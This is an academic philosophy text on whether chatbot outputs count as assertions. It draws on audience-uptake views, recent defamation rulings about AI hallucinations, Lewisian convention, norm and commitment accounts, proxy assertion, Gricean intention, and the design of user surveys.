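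The third case is the reverse of Langton's. An actor shouts "Fire!" because the script requires it, and a spectator who doesn't know the play believes him and runs for the exit. It would be odd to say that the actor had warned the spectator or lied to him. A defender of the sufficiency thesis can point out that the rest of the audience knew the shout was part of the play, or that the spectator should have known, since he had bought a ticket and was looking at a stage.

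The case looks different if the actor is sitting in the stalls in ordinary clothes when he shouts. Many people would say that he had raised a false alarm, and "I was only acting" would not be much of an excuse. His intentions are the same as before, and the only difference is that the people around him couldn't be expected to understand that he was acting. This is probably the best kind of example for the view that force depends on the audience. A critic can still say that the actor is to blame for causing a panic, as he would be if he had set off a smoke alarm, and that we can blame him without calling his shout an assertion.

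### A thousand users

The defender's replies appeal to different audiences: the spectator himself, the rest of the theatre, and a sensible person in the spectator's seat. To see how much the choice of audience matters, suppose that 1,000 users each ask the chatbot about the drug and get the answer "Yes". Suppose also that, in a survey, 700 take the answer as a claim that the drug is safe with alcohol, and 300 take it as a prediction of what text would come next.

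| Who fixes the force | Is the "Yes" an assertion? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each hearer | To 700 users it is, to 300 it isn't | One user changes his mind, for that user only |
| The majority | To all 1,000 users it is | 201 of the 700 change their minds |
| A reasonable hearer | The survey leaves this open | A better argument about what users should understand |

If the way each user takes an answer determines whether it is an assertion, the chatbot made 700 assertions and 300 outputs of another kind. There is no contradiction, because the 1,000 users had separate conversations. This view is harder to apply to a single public post that all 1,000 people read. We would have to say that the post was an assertion to some readers and not to others, and we could judge whether it was a lie only relative to a particular reader.

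The majority view gives one verdict for everyone, and with the invented figures that verdict is stable. If the 1,000 were a random sample of all users, the true share would probably lie between 67% and 73%, so a larger survey would be unlikely to change the result. But the verdict depends on whom we count. If 800 of the users are members of the general public, 640 of whom take the answer as a claim, and 200 are programmers, only 60 of whom do, then counting only the programmers would imply that the chatbot asserted nothing, though it gave them the same answer. The verdict would also change if 201 of the 700 users who take the answer as a claim changed their minds after a course on language models. The chatbot would then no longer be asserting anything, even to the other 499, who knew nothing about the course.

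A reasonable-hearer view avoids these results because it depends on how someone *should* take the "Yes", given what he knows and could easily find out, rather than on how many people take it a certain way. One answer is that he is entitled to treat it as a claim, because the chatbot's maker offers the chatbot as a source of information and he got a direct reply to a direct question. One could also argue that nobody should treat such programs' replies as more than a starting point, because everyone now knows that they make things up. On this view, either the 700 or the 300 could be mistaken about how to take the reply.

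Some people use "reasonable" to mean little more than "typical", which makes the view much the same as the majority view, with the same problems. If the word means more than that, whoever applies it has to judge what hearers are entitled to expect and what care they ought to take, and a survey can't settle those normative questions.

Survey counts are still useful. If 700 out of 1,000 attentive adults take the chatbot's "Yes" as a claim despite a warning on the screen, it is hard to argue that the warning makes it obvious that the "Yes" is not a claim. Standards of reasonable care must also be ones that ordinary people can meet. Even so, someone could say without contradiction that most users are careless.

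### What a reasonable reader would understand

Courts have had to apply a standard of this kind to chatbots, because defamation law depends on how readers would understand a publication's statements about someone. In Georgia, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced an invented summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Georgia law required him to show that readers could reasonably understand the output as "describing actual facts" about him.

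The court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Two of its three grounds, that Walters had shown neither fault nor damages, did not depend on how anyone understood the output. The third was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output to communicate actual facts. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court emphasised that Riehl had received a warning from ChatGPT that it could not open the document, that OpenAI had stated in its terms of use that outputs might be inaccurate, that Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, and that he quickly saw that the summary was fabricated.

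The court seems to treat uptake and belief as the same thing. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes it as saying that a user like Riehl would not have believed that the output was stating facts "without attempting to verify it". But a reader who tries to verify an accusation has usually understood it as one, though not always, since people also check the readings of instruments. Walters had made a similar point about disclaimers. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) describes a brief in which he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by saying that she doesn't know whether the story is true. Her listeners may well discount the story, but they still understand what she is telling them.

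The ruling is also narrow, because the court assumed that a reasonable reader would know most of what Riehl knew. Quinn Emanuel points out that it leaves open what happens when users don't know the output is false. Among the 1,000 users, the verdict under this standard might differ between a pharmacist who has seen the chatbot make mistakes about drugs and a first-time user.

German courts have come to the opposite conclusion about other systems. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the platform X, posted that the campaign group Campact got a high share of its money from federal funds. Campact denied getting any state money, and Hamburg's regional court issued a temporary injunction on 23 September (LG Hamburg 2025). The court held that the "average recipient" would take the post as a factual claim, and that it made no difference that an AI had written it. It said users of X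 would give Grok's posts special weight because Grok describes its own statements as based on facts.

This last step is a prediction about users, and the court cited no survey to support it. The court also decided without an oral hearing, after xAI had offered nothing to show that the claim about Campact was true. A survey could have tested whether users of X give Grok's posts special weight, but not how much an average recipient ought to know about Grok.

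A more detailed judgment came from Munich on 28 May 2026, when LG München I (2026) considered Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Two of them had answered a query about a publisher with "Yes" and linked its business to fraud. Google argued that these were not its "assertions", and that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that readers' ability to check a statement doesn't normally remove liability for it. It found that the overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be of little use if everyone had to check all its sources.

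Under the reasonable-hearer standard stated in the judgment, words have the meaning that an unbiased and reasonable audience would give them, regardless of what the speaker intended or how the person concerned understood them. The court applied a similar test to decide *whose* statement it was. Google had to answer for content if a reasonable average user would think that Google had taken responsibility for it. The court also accepted that the overview expressed nobody's conviction, since an algorithm had produced it, and therefore gave less weight to Google's interest in free expression.

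But the court did not count everything readers might infer. The publisher also wanted it to ban the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means. The court refused because neither overview said this and readers might at most infer it. An inference counts as a hidden factual claim only if the text forces it on readers, so even if all 1,000 users had drawn this one, that alone would not have been enough.

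The law is still unsettled. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) reports that Google settled the Munich case before a higher court could rule, and that a court in Aachen adopted the Munich reasoning on 24 September 2026. In a trade mark dispute in June, a Berlin court had instead treated AI Overviews as a new format for search results, not as Google's own words. In Delaware, Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, allowed a defamation suit over Google's chatbots to proceed but did not decide whether their output can be defamatory, because Google had conceded the point for the purposes of its motion.

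These rulings show how a reasonable-hearer standard works, but they are weak evidence that force depends on the audience. Defamation law protects reputations, and what readers take a text to say can damage a reputation even if nobody has asserted it. Legal categories also differ from philosophical ones. The Munich court classified the sentence saying that the publisher was "known for" dubious business practices as an opinion, not a factual claim, but most philosophers would count a sincere statement of that opinion as an assertion.

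How courts treat surveys depends on the legal question. In American trade mark and false advertising cases, judges regularly admit surveys because they must decide whether a substantial share of consumers is likely to be confused or misled. That share may be well below half, so on such a test the 300 users might matter as much as the 700.

English defamation law goes to the other extreme. The judge gives the words a single ordinary meaning, and the parties may not bring evidence of how readers understood them. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), the House of Lords accepted that some people read only the headlines, but held that the ordinary reader reads the whole article. The Munich court, by contrast, relied on German decisions that protect people against what a hurried reader gathers from a front page, as long as the text there is complete in itself. The two courts disagreed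 about whether readers who stop at the headline should count, and they could have done so even if they had agreed on how many such readers there are.

Facts about users can still change the standard over time. Tedone suggests that the finding in *Walters* will be harder to sustain as people come to trust AI more and use it for more of their decisions. If she is right, then on a reasonable-hearer view the same "Yes" could become an assertion without any change in the program.

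### What a survey would have to ask

On any view of this kind, whether an output is an assertion depends on how its hearers take it. Kneer's participants, however, were onlookers who judged what a robot had said to a hotel guest. A survey about uptake should let participants ask a chatbot their own questions, then ask them about the answer straight afterwards.

Researchers should mainly ask participants what the chatbot did and offer realistic answers, such as that it told them the drug was safe, made a guess, passed on what its sources say or produced likely text. Participants should also be able to answer that the company told them, or that nobody did. Researchers should ask separately whether participants *believed* the answer. Otherwise, someone like Riehl, who may have understood the accusation and rejected it, could be counted as having been told nothing.

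If whether an output is an assertion depends on how each hearer takes it, these answers are enough. If it depends on how most hearers take it, the researchers must also specify the population in advance and sample it properly. If it depends on how a reasonable hearer would take it, they need to know what participants knew about chatbots and which warnings they noticed. They could show a warning to a randomly chosen half of the participants and see whether fewer of them take the "Yes" as a claim. If 70% of both groups take it as a claim, the warning made no difference, and it is harder to argue that it should have.

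The sleep-talker case suggests that surveys could also give participants a short, fair explanation of how the program produced its answer, then ask them again what had happened. Some might answer, "It told me the drug was safe, but I trust it less now." Others might say, "I thought it had told me something." People who gave the second answer would be correcting themselves, as the man's wife did, so a follower of Sbisà could not count their first answers as uptake that still stands.

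## Does it depend on convention and social norms?

Hearers usually learn how to take a "Yes" from the people around them, who treat such answers as information, complain when they turn out to be false and expect others to do the same. Many philosophers think that this shared practice gives an utterance its force, whatever one particular hearer makes of it. A survey seems well suited to finding out about shared practices. Whether it could settle if the chatbot's "Yes" is an assertion depends on who has to take part in the practice, and how.

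### Lewis's conditions

David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of such practices in his book *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account and the work that followed it as arguably still the received view. For Lewis, a convention solves a coordination problem, in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to do this. For example, some groups greet each other with a handshake and others with a bow, and either works if everyone does the same. Not every regularity is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) contrasts eating and sleeping, which everyone does, with driving on the right, which Americans do by convention.

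Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. The regularity must meet five conditions, which Smit quotes from the book, and the population must have common knowledge that it meets them. Lewis later allowed for some exceptions. The table applies the conditions to a regularity in which chatbots state what is true and users take their statements as claims.

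| Lewis's condition | What it requires of users | What it requires of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone conforms | They take its statements as claims | It states what is true |
| Everyone expects everyone else to conform | They expect true statements from it, and expect other users to take these as claims | It expects users to take its statements as claims |
| Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions | They all want statements and responses to match | It wants this too |
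| Everyone prefers that everyone conform, if all or all but one do | Each would rather join in than be the exception | It would rather state what is true if users rely on it |
| Everyone would likewise prefer general conformity to some rival regularity, if all or all but one followed that | They would treat its statements as mere drafts if everyone else did | It would rather produce drafts if users treated its statements that way |

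A survey could test everything in the column about users. Researchers could give people a chatbot's answer, see what they do with it, and ask what they think most other users would do. Preferences are harder to measure, since people don't always predict well how they would behave under a different practice. It would help to run an experiment in which researchers tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that most users treat chatbot answers as drafts, tell the other half nothing, and compare how the two groups treat the next answer.

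The column about the chatbot is different. David Hume, whose account of convention Lewis developed, gives the example of two men in a boat who row in time without ever agreeing to. Suppose a motor replaces one of the men and moves his oar at a steady pace. The other man still times his strokes to it, and someone on the bank sees the same strokes as before. But the man and the motor don't have a convention, because the motor's pace doesn't depend on any expectation that the man will keep time. A sensor could let the motor adjust to his stroke, but it would still have no preference for getting the boat across the lake.

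A language model that developers have adjusted using people's ratings is a bit like the motor with the sensor. It can also "do otherwise" in one sense, since the same program will write false sentences if a user asks for a story. But Lewis also requires that a party to a convention follow it because the others do, and that it would follow the rival practice if they followed that. Users can say whether they think the chatbot has such reasons, but their answers don't determine whether it does.

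As Schwarz explains in *Language Use Without Trust*, Lewis held in 1969 that a population uses a language by a convention of truthfulness, and in 1975 he changed this to a convention of truthfulness and trust. On the earlier version, people who merely read a chatbot's answers aren't conforming to anything, so a survey of them shows at most what they expect of the speaker. On the later version, their trust is half of the regularity. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, explains that a member of the group who utters a sentence ordinarily believes what it means, and a member who hears it ordinarily comes to believe this too, unless he already did.

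A survey can check the hearer's half of the convention, but it would have to ask whether users *believe* the "Yes", which for Austin is a question about the utterance's effects. It can't check the speaker's half. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes Lewis as saying that to be truthful in a language is "to try never to utter" sentences that are untrue in it. Users could believe every answer they get even if nothing had tried to avoid untrue sentences.

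According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions*, Lewis held that a language is a function from sentences to meanings, and that convention makes a community use one such function rather than another. This would explain why "safe" means *safe* when a chatbot outputs it. Stone and Stojnić could agree, since this concerns only what the output means, not whether it is an assertion.

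### A convention among users alone

A convention-based account of assertion could leave the chatbot out of the population whose expectations and preferences sustain the convention. Paper can be money by convention without expecting or preferring anything, and perhaps a convention among users makes a chatbot's outputs assertions in the same way. All the conditions would then be about users, so a survey could test them all.

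Users may not have such a convention even if they widely agree. A user who relies on the chatbot because it is usually right has that reason whatever other people do, just as he could rely on an accurate thermometer that nobody else had heard of. Other people's habits matter more when he has to justify himself to them. "The chatbot told me" only works as an explanation to his employer if she accepts explanations of that kind. So there may be a convention in some offices but not among people who use chatbots for private decisions, such as what to have for dinner.

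Even a real convention among users that chatbot outputs are assertions might not be enough to make them assertions. Drivers stop at red lights by convention, and in a survey almost all of them would say that a red light means "stop". Many would say that the light *tells* them to stop, but a traffic light doesn't give orders. If anybody does, it is the authority that put the light there. Convention can make paper money without the paper doing anything. It can also determine what counts as asserting, but somebody still has to make the assertion. It would beg the question to say that a chatbot can't do this, but the convention among users doesn't show that it can.

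### Rules about when one may assert

A convention in Lewis's sense hardly needs enforcing, because everyone wants to follow it as long as the others do. Assertion also seems to have rules that people are tempted to break and are blamed for breaking. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that a single rule defines assertion: one must assert something only if one knows it. Other philosophers replace knowledge with truth, belief or justification, and experimenters have tested which of these rules people apply. Whichever rule is right, we first need to know what makes a speaker subject to it.

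On Williamson's theory, a pharmacist who guesses "Yes" breaks the rule but still asserts that the drug is safe. So a chatbot that knew nothing about drugs could still make assertions about them, though improper ones, provided that the rule was in force for it.

Even if users hold the chatbot to the knowledge rule and object whenever it guesses, the rule may not be in force for it. Williams and Bayne quote Peter Pagin's comparison with chess, which nobody can play unless its rules are in force. They also list conditions that philosophers have set for the rules of assertion to be in force for a speaker, including that the speaker understands the rules or intentionally commits to them. If either condition is necessary, users' objections alone can't put the knowledge rule in force for the chatbot.

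These requirements may be too strong. A tourist in Britain has to drive on the left even if he has never heard of the rule, and the police can fine him if he doesn't. The rule binds him without his understanding or consent, but it does so because he is driving a car. A boulder that rolls onto the road doesn't break the Highway Code, even if every resident insists that it does. The residents' attitudes can decide which rule drivers are under, but they can't put something under a rule unless it is capable of following one.

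Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), say that all norm-based theories raise the question of what it is to follow a norm and whether a machine-learning system is the kind of thing that can do so. They expect philosophers to arrive at a more abstract notion of asserting or saying that fits these systems. Williams and Bayne are sceptical. They say that someone would first have to develop such a theory and then show that it was better than the existing ones by some agreed standard, and that Cappelen and Dever do neither.

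Users' complaints are also difficult to read as evidence about assertion, because a rule that governs assertion may govern other acts too. Ball, in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, compares the knowledge rule with the chess rule that one may castle only if neither the king nor the rook has moved before. Someone who knew only this rule wouldn't know what castling was, and the same restriction could govern a different move. Ball thinks a fuller account of assertion can deal with the problem, but it is still a problem for surveys. People may hold a surgeon to a knowledge rule, thinking she should give a transfusion only if she knows the patient's blood group, but giving a transfusion isn't asserting anything. So if participants say that a chatbot should answer "Yes" only if it knows, we still have to find out what they think it is doing when it answers.

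### Taking on a commitment

Other theories concern the responsibilities a speaker takes on by asserting something. In *Asserting* (1983), Robert Brandom held that someone who asserts a claim authorises others to repeat it and commits to justifying it if challenged. John MacFarlane adds that the speaker may have to take the claim back. Bart Geurts treats a commitment as a relation between a speaker, a hearer and a proposition, so the pharmacist is committed *to the customer* to act in line with the claim that the drug is safe. Marsili holds that whoever asserts a claim is open to criticism if it is false and has to defend it if someone reasonably questions it.

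Chatbots are good at behaving as if they had commitments like these. Williams and Bayne observe that chatbots defend and explain their outputs, mostly avoid contradicting them in the next line, and withdraw them when a user shows that they are wrong. Williams and Bayne infer that the initial case for counting chatbots as asserters is much stronger than the case for clocks or thermometers, but not that chatbots are asserters.

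Ball argues that assertions must create commitments, because otherwise a retraction would have nothing to cancel. A speaker who retracts a statement has still made it, but he is no longer committed to its truth. Suppose the user objects that his doctor has warned him about the drug, and the chatbot replies, "I apologise. It is not safe with alcohol." A minute later it may answer "Yes" to somebody else who asks whether it is safe. If a pharmacist did that, the first customer could fairly say that the pharmacist had never really taken his answer back. One could reply that the chatbot has separate commitments in each conversation, or that it never had any to cancel. The user reads the same apology in either case, so his reaction to it won't help us decide.

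Brandom's later account of where commitments come from gives much more support to using surveys. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, quotes a 1994 passage where Brandom says that commitments are social statuses, which exist because the members of a linguistic community take and treat individuals as committed. On a simple reading, the chatbot is committed to the "Yes" if enough people treat it as committed, which is close to the bridge principle. But Brandom has in mind what people do, such as demanding reasons, and survey answers are only indirect evidence of that.

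Schlangen concludes that chatbots don't assert. He argues that if breaking a commitment can't have consequences, there was no commitment. People who make claims without good reason annoy others, lose their standing or, in serious cases, go to prison. He considers the reply that users may abandon a chatbot that answers badly, or that its developers may retrain it, but thinks this provides only a semblance of accountability, and only in the aggregate. He also shows how the argument can run in reverse. If only persons can assert, someone who is sure that chatbots assert will conclude that they are persons.

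A follower of Brandom might answer that the community decides the consequences too. People could agree to keep a public record of a chatbot's errors and to ban it after the hundredth error. But it isn't clear that this would be a consequence *for the chatbot* rather than for its owner and users.

### A thermometer with a feedback button

That doubt is central to Butlin and Viebahn's argument, published in the journal *Ergo* in August 2025. They set two requirements for assertion, a descriptive function and openness to sanctions, and a chatbot can meet the first more easily.

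On their view, a language model trained only to predict text does not meet this condition, because its outputs may have no function beyond being probable. The fine-tuned models that may meet it are those that developers have trained further for "correctness" or for "groundedness", which roughly means that a source supports the model's answers.

The requirement of sanctions comes from their view of assertion as a social practice with norms. A speaker who breaks these norms loses credibility, and Butlin and Viebahn think that this counts as a sanction only under three conditions:

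1. The agents that the speaker interacts with keep track of its credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

They accept that people can keep track of how accurate and consistent a chatbot is, and that some chatbots may be sensitive to such assessments, because human assessments during fine-tuning shape what a model does. But they argue that losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests. Their examples are LaMDA and Sparrow, which Google and DeepMind built before ChatGPT came out, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on how well a system performs.

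To show why the condition about interests is needed, Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a button that people can press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its credibility, and it responds to their verdicts, yet it seems implausible that it asserts anything about the temperature or that anyone can sanction it. They don't define interests, but they suggest that to have them, a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its environment.

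The thermometer example is weaker than it looks, because a thermometer lacks much besides interests. It can't answer a question, give a reason or withdraw a claim, and any of these might explain why we don't think of it as asserting. To isolate the role of interests, we would need something that does nearly everything a speaker does but has nothing at stake. If Butlin and Viebahn are right about chatbots, they fit that description, but people disagree about whether chatbots assert.

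Young children also pose a problem for the condition. Williams and Bayne imagine a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today, and they see no robust sense in which losing credibility would be bad for her. They classify her as a proto-asserter, and argue that a chatbot that meets some of the conditions for sanctions belongs in the same category. Anyone who thinks the toddler simply asserted that she went to the zoo has a reason to reject the condition outright.

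Still, something beyond other people's attitudes seems necessary. In 1457 a court in Savigny, Burgundy, sentenced a sow to hang for killing a child. The community held her to its law against murder, and the penalty was bad for her, but she could not have guided her behaviour by the law. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a chatbot has the opposite shortcoming, because its developers can adjust it to people's verdicts but the verdicts don't harm it.

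A survey can show whether users keep track of a chatbot's credibility. Researchers could give participants a series of answers about drugs, reveal which were false and measure how much each mistake lowers their trust in the next answer. To find out whether the chatbot is sensitive to judgements of its credibility, they would have to look at how its developers trained it and test how it behaves. The people who rated its answers during training may also have been quite different from its current users. Users can only guess whether losing credibility is bad for the chatbot, and they could be wrong even if they all believed that it suffers when they stop trusting it.

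So a theory can treat assertion as a thoroughly social practice and still require something of the speaker that the audience can't observe. The bridge principle then fails for much the same reason as it does on theories that require a belief or an intention.

### Speaking for the company

Even if a chatbot has nothing to lose when people stop believing it, the company behind it does. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make *proxy assertions*, in which one party asserts something through another. Philip Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) proposed an account of this kind. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour, and when she asks for it, she is making his request. Nickel thinks ultimate responsibility for a machine's speech similarly lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

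In *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department whose AI system issues fines for traffic offences. No officer reads each notice, but the department implicitly endorses all of them. Arora's 2024 account counts even talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions. On these views, the machine doesn't need to understand or want anything, because the person or organisation behind it can meet the requirements for assertion.

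With a general chatbot, it is harder to say who that is. Nobody at the company wrote the "Yes" about the drug, or read it before the user did. Williams and Bayne contrast such outputs with a recorded announcement like "Please mind the gap", which somebody composed for the purpose. According to *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich 2026), some outputs may be proxy assertions if human principals have suitably authorised or adopted them. A company that warns users that answers may be false seems to withhold that authorisation. It would also be odd for a company to adopt every answer in advance, when its chatbot may tell one user "Yes" and the next "No".

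Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem, which Williams and Bayne use against the whole approach. Someone who reads out a statement for somebody else is only a conduit. A spokeswoman who can choose what to say on her employer's behalf makes assertions of her own, about what her employer thinks, and others can sanction her if she gets it wrong. A chatbot works out its own answers, so it isn't much like someone reading a script. If it is like the spokeswoman, it needs the abilities that proxy accounts were supposed to make unnecessary. Ball's example of a translator falls in between. He chooses his own words, but nobody should rebuke him if what he translates is false, because the claim isn't his. The comparison doesn't help with the "Yes", though, because the chatbot has no original to translate.

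Guido Löhr objects in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that companies can't take on the right kind of responsibility. He accepts the proxy account for shopping by voice. If you order chocolate through Alexa and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But he also imagines "Alexa 2.0", a companion with a warning in its manual that it needs about a year to learn its owner's habits. One day it says that the sun is shining when it isn't. The owner got what Amazon promised, a device that would make mistakes while it learned, so resenting Amazon for this particular statement would be out of place.

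But Löhr thinks an assertion normally makes someone accountable to the hearer in particular, and the company's general liability for faulty products is not accountability of this kind. If neither the company nor the chatbot can be accountable in this way, there is a "speech act responsibility gap". Löhr would rather extend our notion of responsibility to some chatbots than conclude that they don't speak and that we have no language for what they do.

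Companies can sometimes bear this kind of accountability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable to a customer because the chatbot on its website had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Löhr's objection is strongest for the companion that has spent a year adapting to its owner. He could reply that the airline's chatbot had not done this and was there to give information about the airline's own fares.

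But even where no person has asserted a chatbot's output, it doesn't follow that the chatbot has. If an assertion requires somebody who is accountable to the hearer, and nobody is, the natural conclusion is that nobody has asserted anything. Having no good verb for what the chatbot did may be inconvenient, but people manage to discuss search results and instrument readings without one.

A survey that asks only whether "the chatbot" asserted something could miss proxy assertions. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 400 think the chatbot told them the drug was safe, 350 think the company told them through the chatbot, and 250 think nobody told them anything. If the survey asks only about the chatbot, 60% may say no, and the researchers may report that most users don't take the "Yes" as an assertion, even though 75% take it as an assertion by either the chatbot or the company.

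Users' answers would be only part of the evidence for whether the company asserted something through its chatbot. That also depends on what the company authorised and what it invited users to rely on, and much of this is on record in its advertising and terms of use. In this respect, proxy assertion is easier to investigate than a chatbot's interests.

### What a survey of norms should measure

Asking survey participants whether they think somebody should answer for what a chatbot says would measure only what each of them personally approves of. It wouldn't show whether there is a norm that somebody must, because a norm also depends on what people expect of each other.

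In *The Grammar of Society* (2006) and *Norms in the Wild* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates these attitudes. On her account, a group has a social norm if enough of its members know a rule and prefer to follow it *on condition that* they expect most others to follow it and to think that people ought to. For the "Yes" about the drug, she would want at least three different questions:

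| What it measures | Example |
|---|---|
| Personal belief | If the "Yes" is false, should somebody have to correct it? |
| Expectation about what others do | How many users out of 100 would demand a correction? |
| Expectation about what others approve of | How many users out of 100 think that somebody should have to correct it? |

People's own beliefs can differ from what they think others believe. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in a 2020 study that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women's working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. After learning the true figure, they were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Chatbot users might have similar mistaken expectations. Most of them might privately regard the "Yes" as a mere printout but treat it as somebody's word because they suppose their colleagues do. A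 survey of personal beliefs would then show no norm, although people were behaving as if there were one.

Researchers can pay participants for correctly guessing how the others answered, which gives participants a reason to report what they really expect. To find out whether people's own preferences depend on these expectations, researchers would also have to vary the expectations, as in the experiment about treating answers as drafts. The choice of population matters, as it does in a survey of uptake. A pharmacist may expect her colleagues to check everything a chatbot says about drugs, while her teenage son may not expect that of his friends.

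The study of answers at an airport counter left open whether people judge a chatbot as a speaker or as a device. Researchers could find out by asking participants what they would want after a false "Yes", and from whom. A user who only wants the next answer to be right is asking for a repair. If he wants someone to admit to telling him something false, he is treating the "Yes" as an assertion, and it matters whether he expects that admission from the chatbot or from the company.

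## Does it depend on states of the speaker that users cannot see?

Many philosophers hold that a speaker asserts something only if she means her audience to believe it, or something similar. On their accounts, a chatbot's "Yes" is an assertion only if whoever or whatever produced it had certain states of mind, or at least was capable of having them. Users see only the text, so they have to guess whether there were any such states.

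### Meaning to be believed

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) asked how telling someone something differs from merely getting him to think it. If I leave a man's handkerchief near a murder scene to make a detective suspect him, I haven't told the detective anything, partly because I don't want the detective to notice my intention.

Openly showing someone something isn't enough to mean something by it. Suppose I show Mr X a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he had found it lying in his room. If I draw the scene instead, he will conclude something about his wife only if he realises that I mean to inform him and am not just doodling. Grice says that I meant something by the drawing, but not by the photograph.

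On this account, a pharmacist who tells a customer "Yes" has three intentions, each built on the one before:

1. She intends him to believe that the drug is safe with alcohol.
2. She intends him to recognise that she intends this.
3. She intends this recognition to be part of what leads him to believe it.

Others have extended Grice's general account of meaning to speech acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes a speech act as a type of act that one can perform by meaning that one is doing so. According to the philosopher Daniel Harris, I assert that Oslo is north of Copenhagen if I intend, in this communicative way, for my addressee to believe it.

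People rarely plan their remarks in such detail, and Grice denied that he was filling our conversations with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He wrote that when a speaker has made no explicit plan, we take her to intend what people normally convey with those words. This rule helps us work out *which* intention a speaker has. When somebody asks whether the drug is safe, "Yes" normally conveys that it is, but the rule doesn't show that a chatbot that answers "Yes" has any intentions.

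### What a liar needs

Some early accounts held that a speaker must believe a claim in order to assert it. Williams and Bayne think this is probably too strong, because people make insincere assertions. Suppose a customer asks whether a drug is safe with alcohol, and the pharmacist, who knows it is dangerous, says "Yes" to get rid of old stock. She has still asserted that it is safe, because otherwise she wouldn't have lied. So most accounts require only that the speaker be capable of believing or disbelieving what she says.

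Kent Bach and Robert Harnish's 1979 definition allows a lie to be an assertion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a speaker asserts something if and only if he expresses the belief that it is so and the intention that the hearer believe it too. In their sense, a speaker expresses an attitude when he intends the hearer to take his words as a reason to think he has it. The dishonest pharmacist doesn't have the belief, but she intends the customer to think she does. A chatbot that believed its answer but couldn't form intentions would therefore fail to meet this definition.

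Bernard Williams's 1973 remark tying assertion to deciding what to say was about a machine he had imagined. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a seminar handout on the debate about whether people can choose their beliefs, summarises the example. The machine has internal states that can be true or false and that rest on evidence, but it has no will, so it can't choose to be insincere. Williams thought we might credit it with something like knowledge, but not with belief, and that its "assertions" belonged in "heavy scare-quotes".

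Unlike Williams's machine, chatbots can output sentences that conflict with their other answers, for instance when a user asks for a convincing lie. It is still disputed whether a chatbot *decides* to do this, and whether it has a belief that the lie contradicts.

The more elaborate requirements may exclude some human speakers too. A student in an oral exam asserts that Madrid is the capital of Spain without intending the examiner to learn this from her. Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults in conversation often rely on rough shortcuts instead of working out what the other person thinks. So a chatbot without Grice's third intention might lack only something that many human asserters also lack. A chatbot that couldn't believe or intend anything at all would be harder to count as an asserter.

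On all these accounts, whether the "Yes" is an assertion depends on the speaker's states, and users' opinions can only be evidence about those states.

### How much a user's opinion is worth

A user's verdict is good evidence only if it would probably have been different had the states been absent. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, lets us calculate how good it is:

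P(states | "asserts") = P("asserts" | states) × P(states) / P("asserts")

Here P(states) is the probability, before we ask anyone, that the system has the states. P("asserts" | states) is the probability that a user says "it asserts" if the system has them, and P("asserts") is the overall probability that a user says so.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally fluent systems, 200 of them have the required states, and one user judges each system. The prior probability that a system has the states is then 20%. All the numbers in the table are invented.

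| | Users who can hardly tell the systems apart | Users who can tell them apart fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| "Asserts", of the 200 with the states | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| "Asserts", of the 800 without them | 680 (85%) | 160 (20%) |
| Chance of the states after "asserts" | 180 of 860, about 21% | 180 of 340, about 53% |
| Chance of the states after "doesn't assert" | 20 of 140, about 14% | 20 of 660, about 3% |

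Both groups of users say "asserts" in 90% of the cases where the states are present. The less discerning users say it nearly as often when the states are absent, so their verdict raises the probability that the states are present by only one percentage point. The more discerning users' verdict raises it to 53%. That figure is not higher because systems without the states are four times as common, so even a fairly low rate of mistakes produces many false positives.

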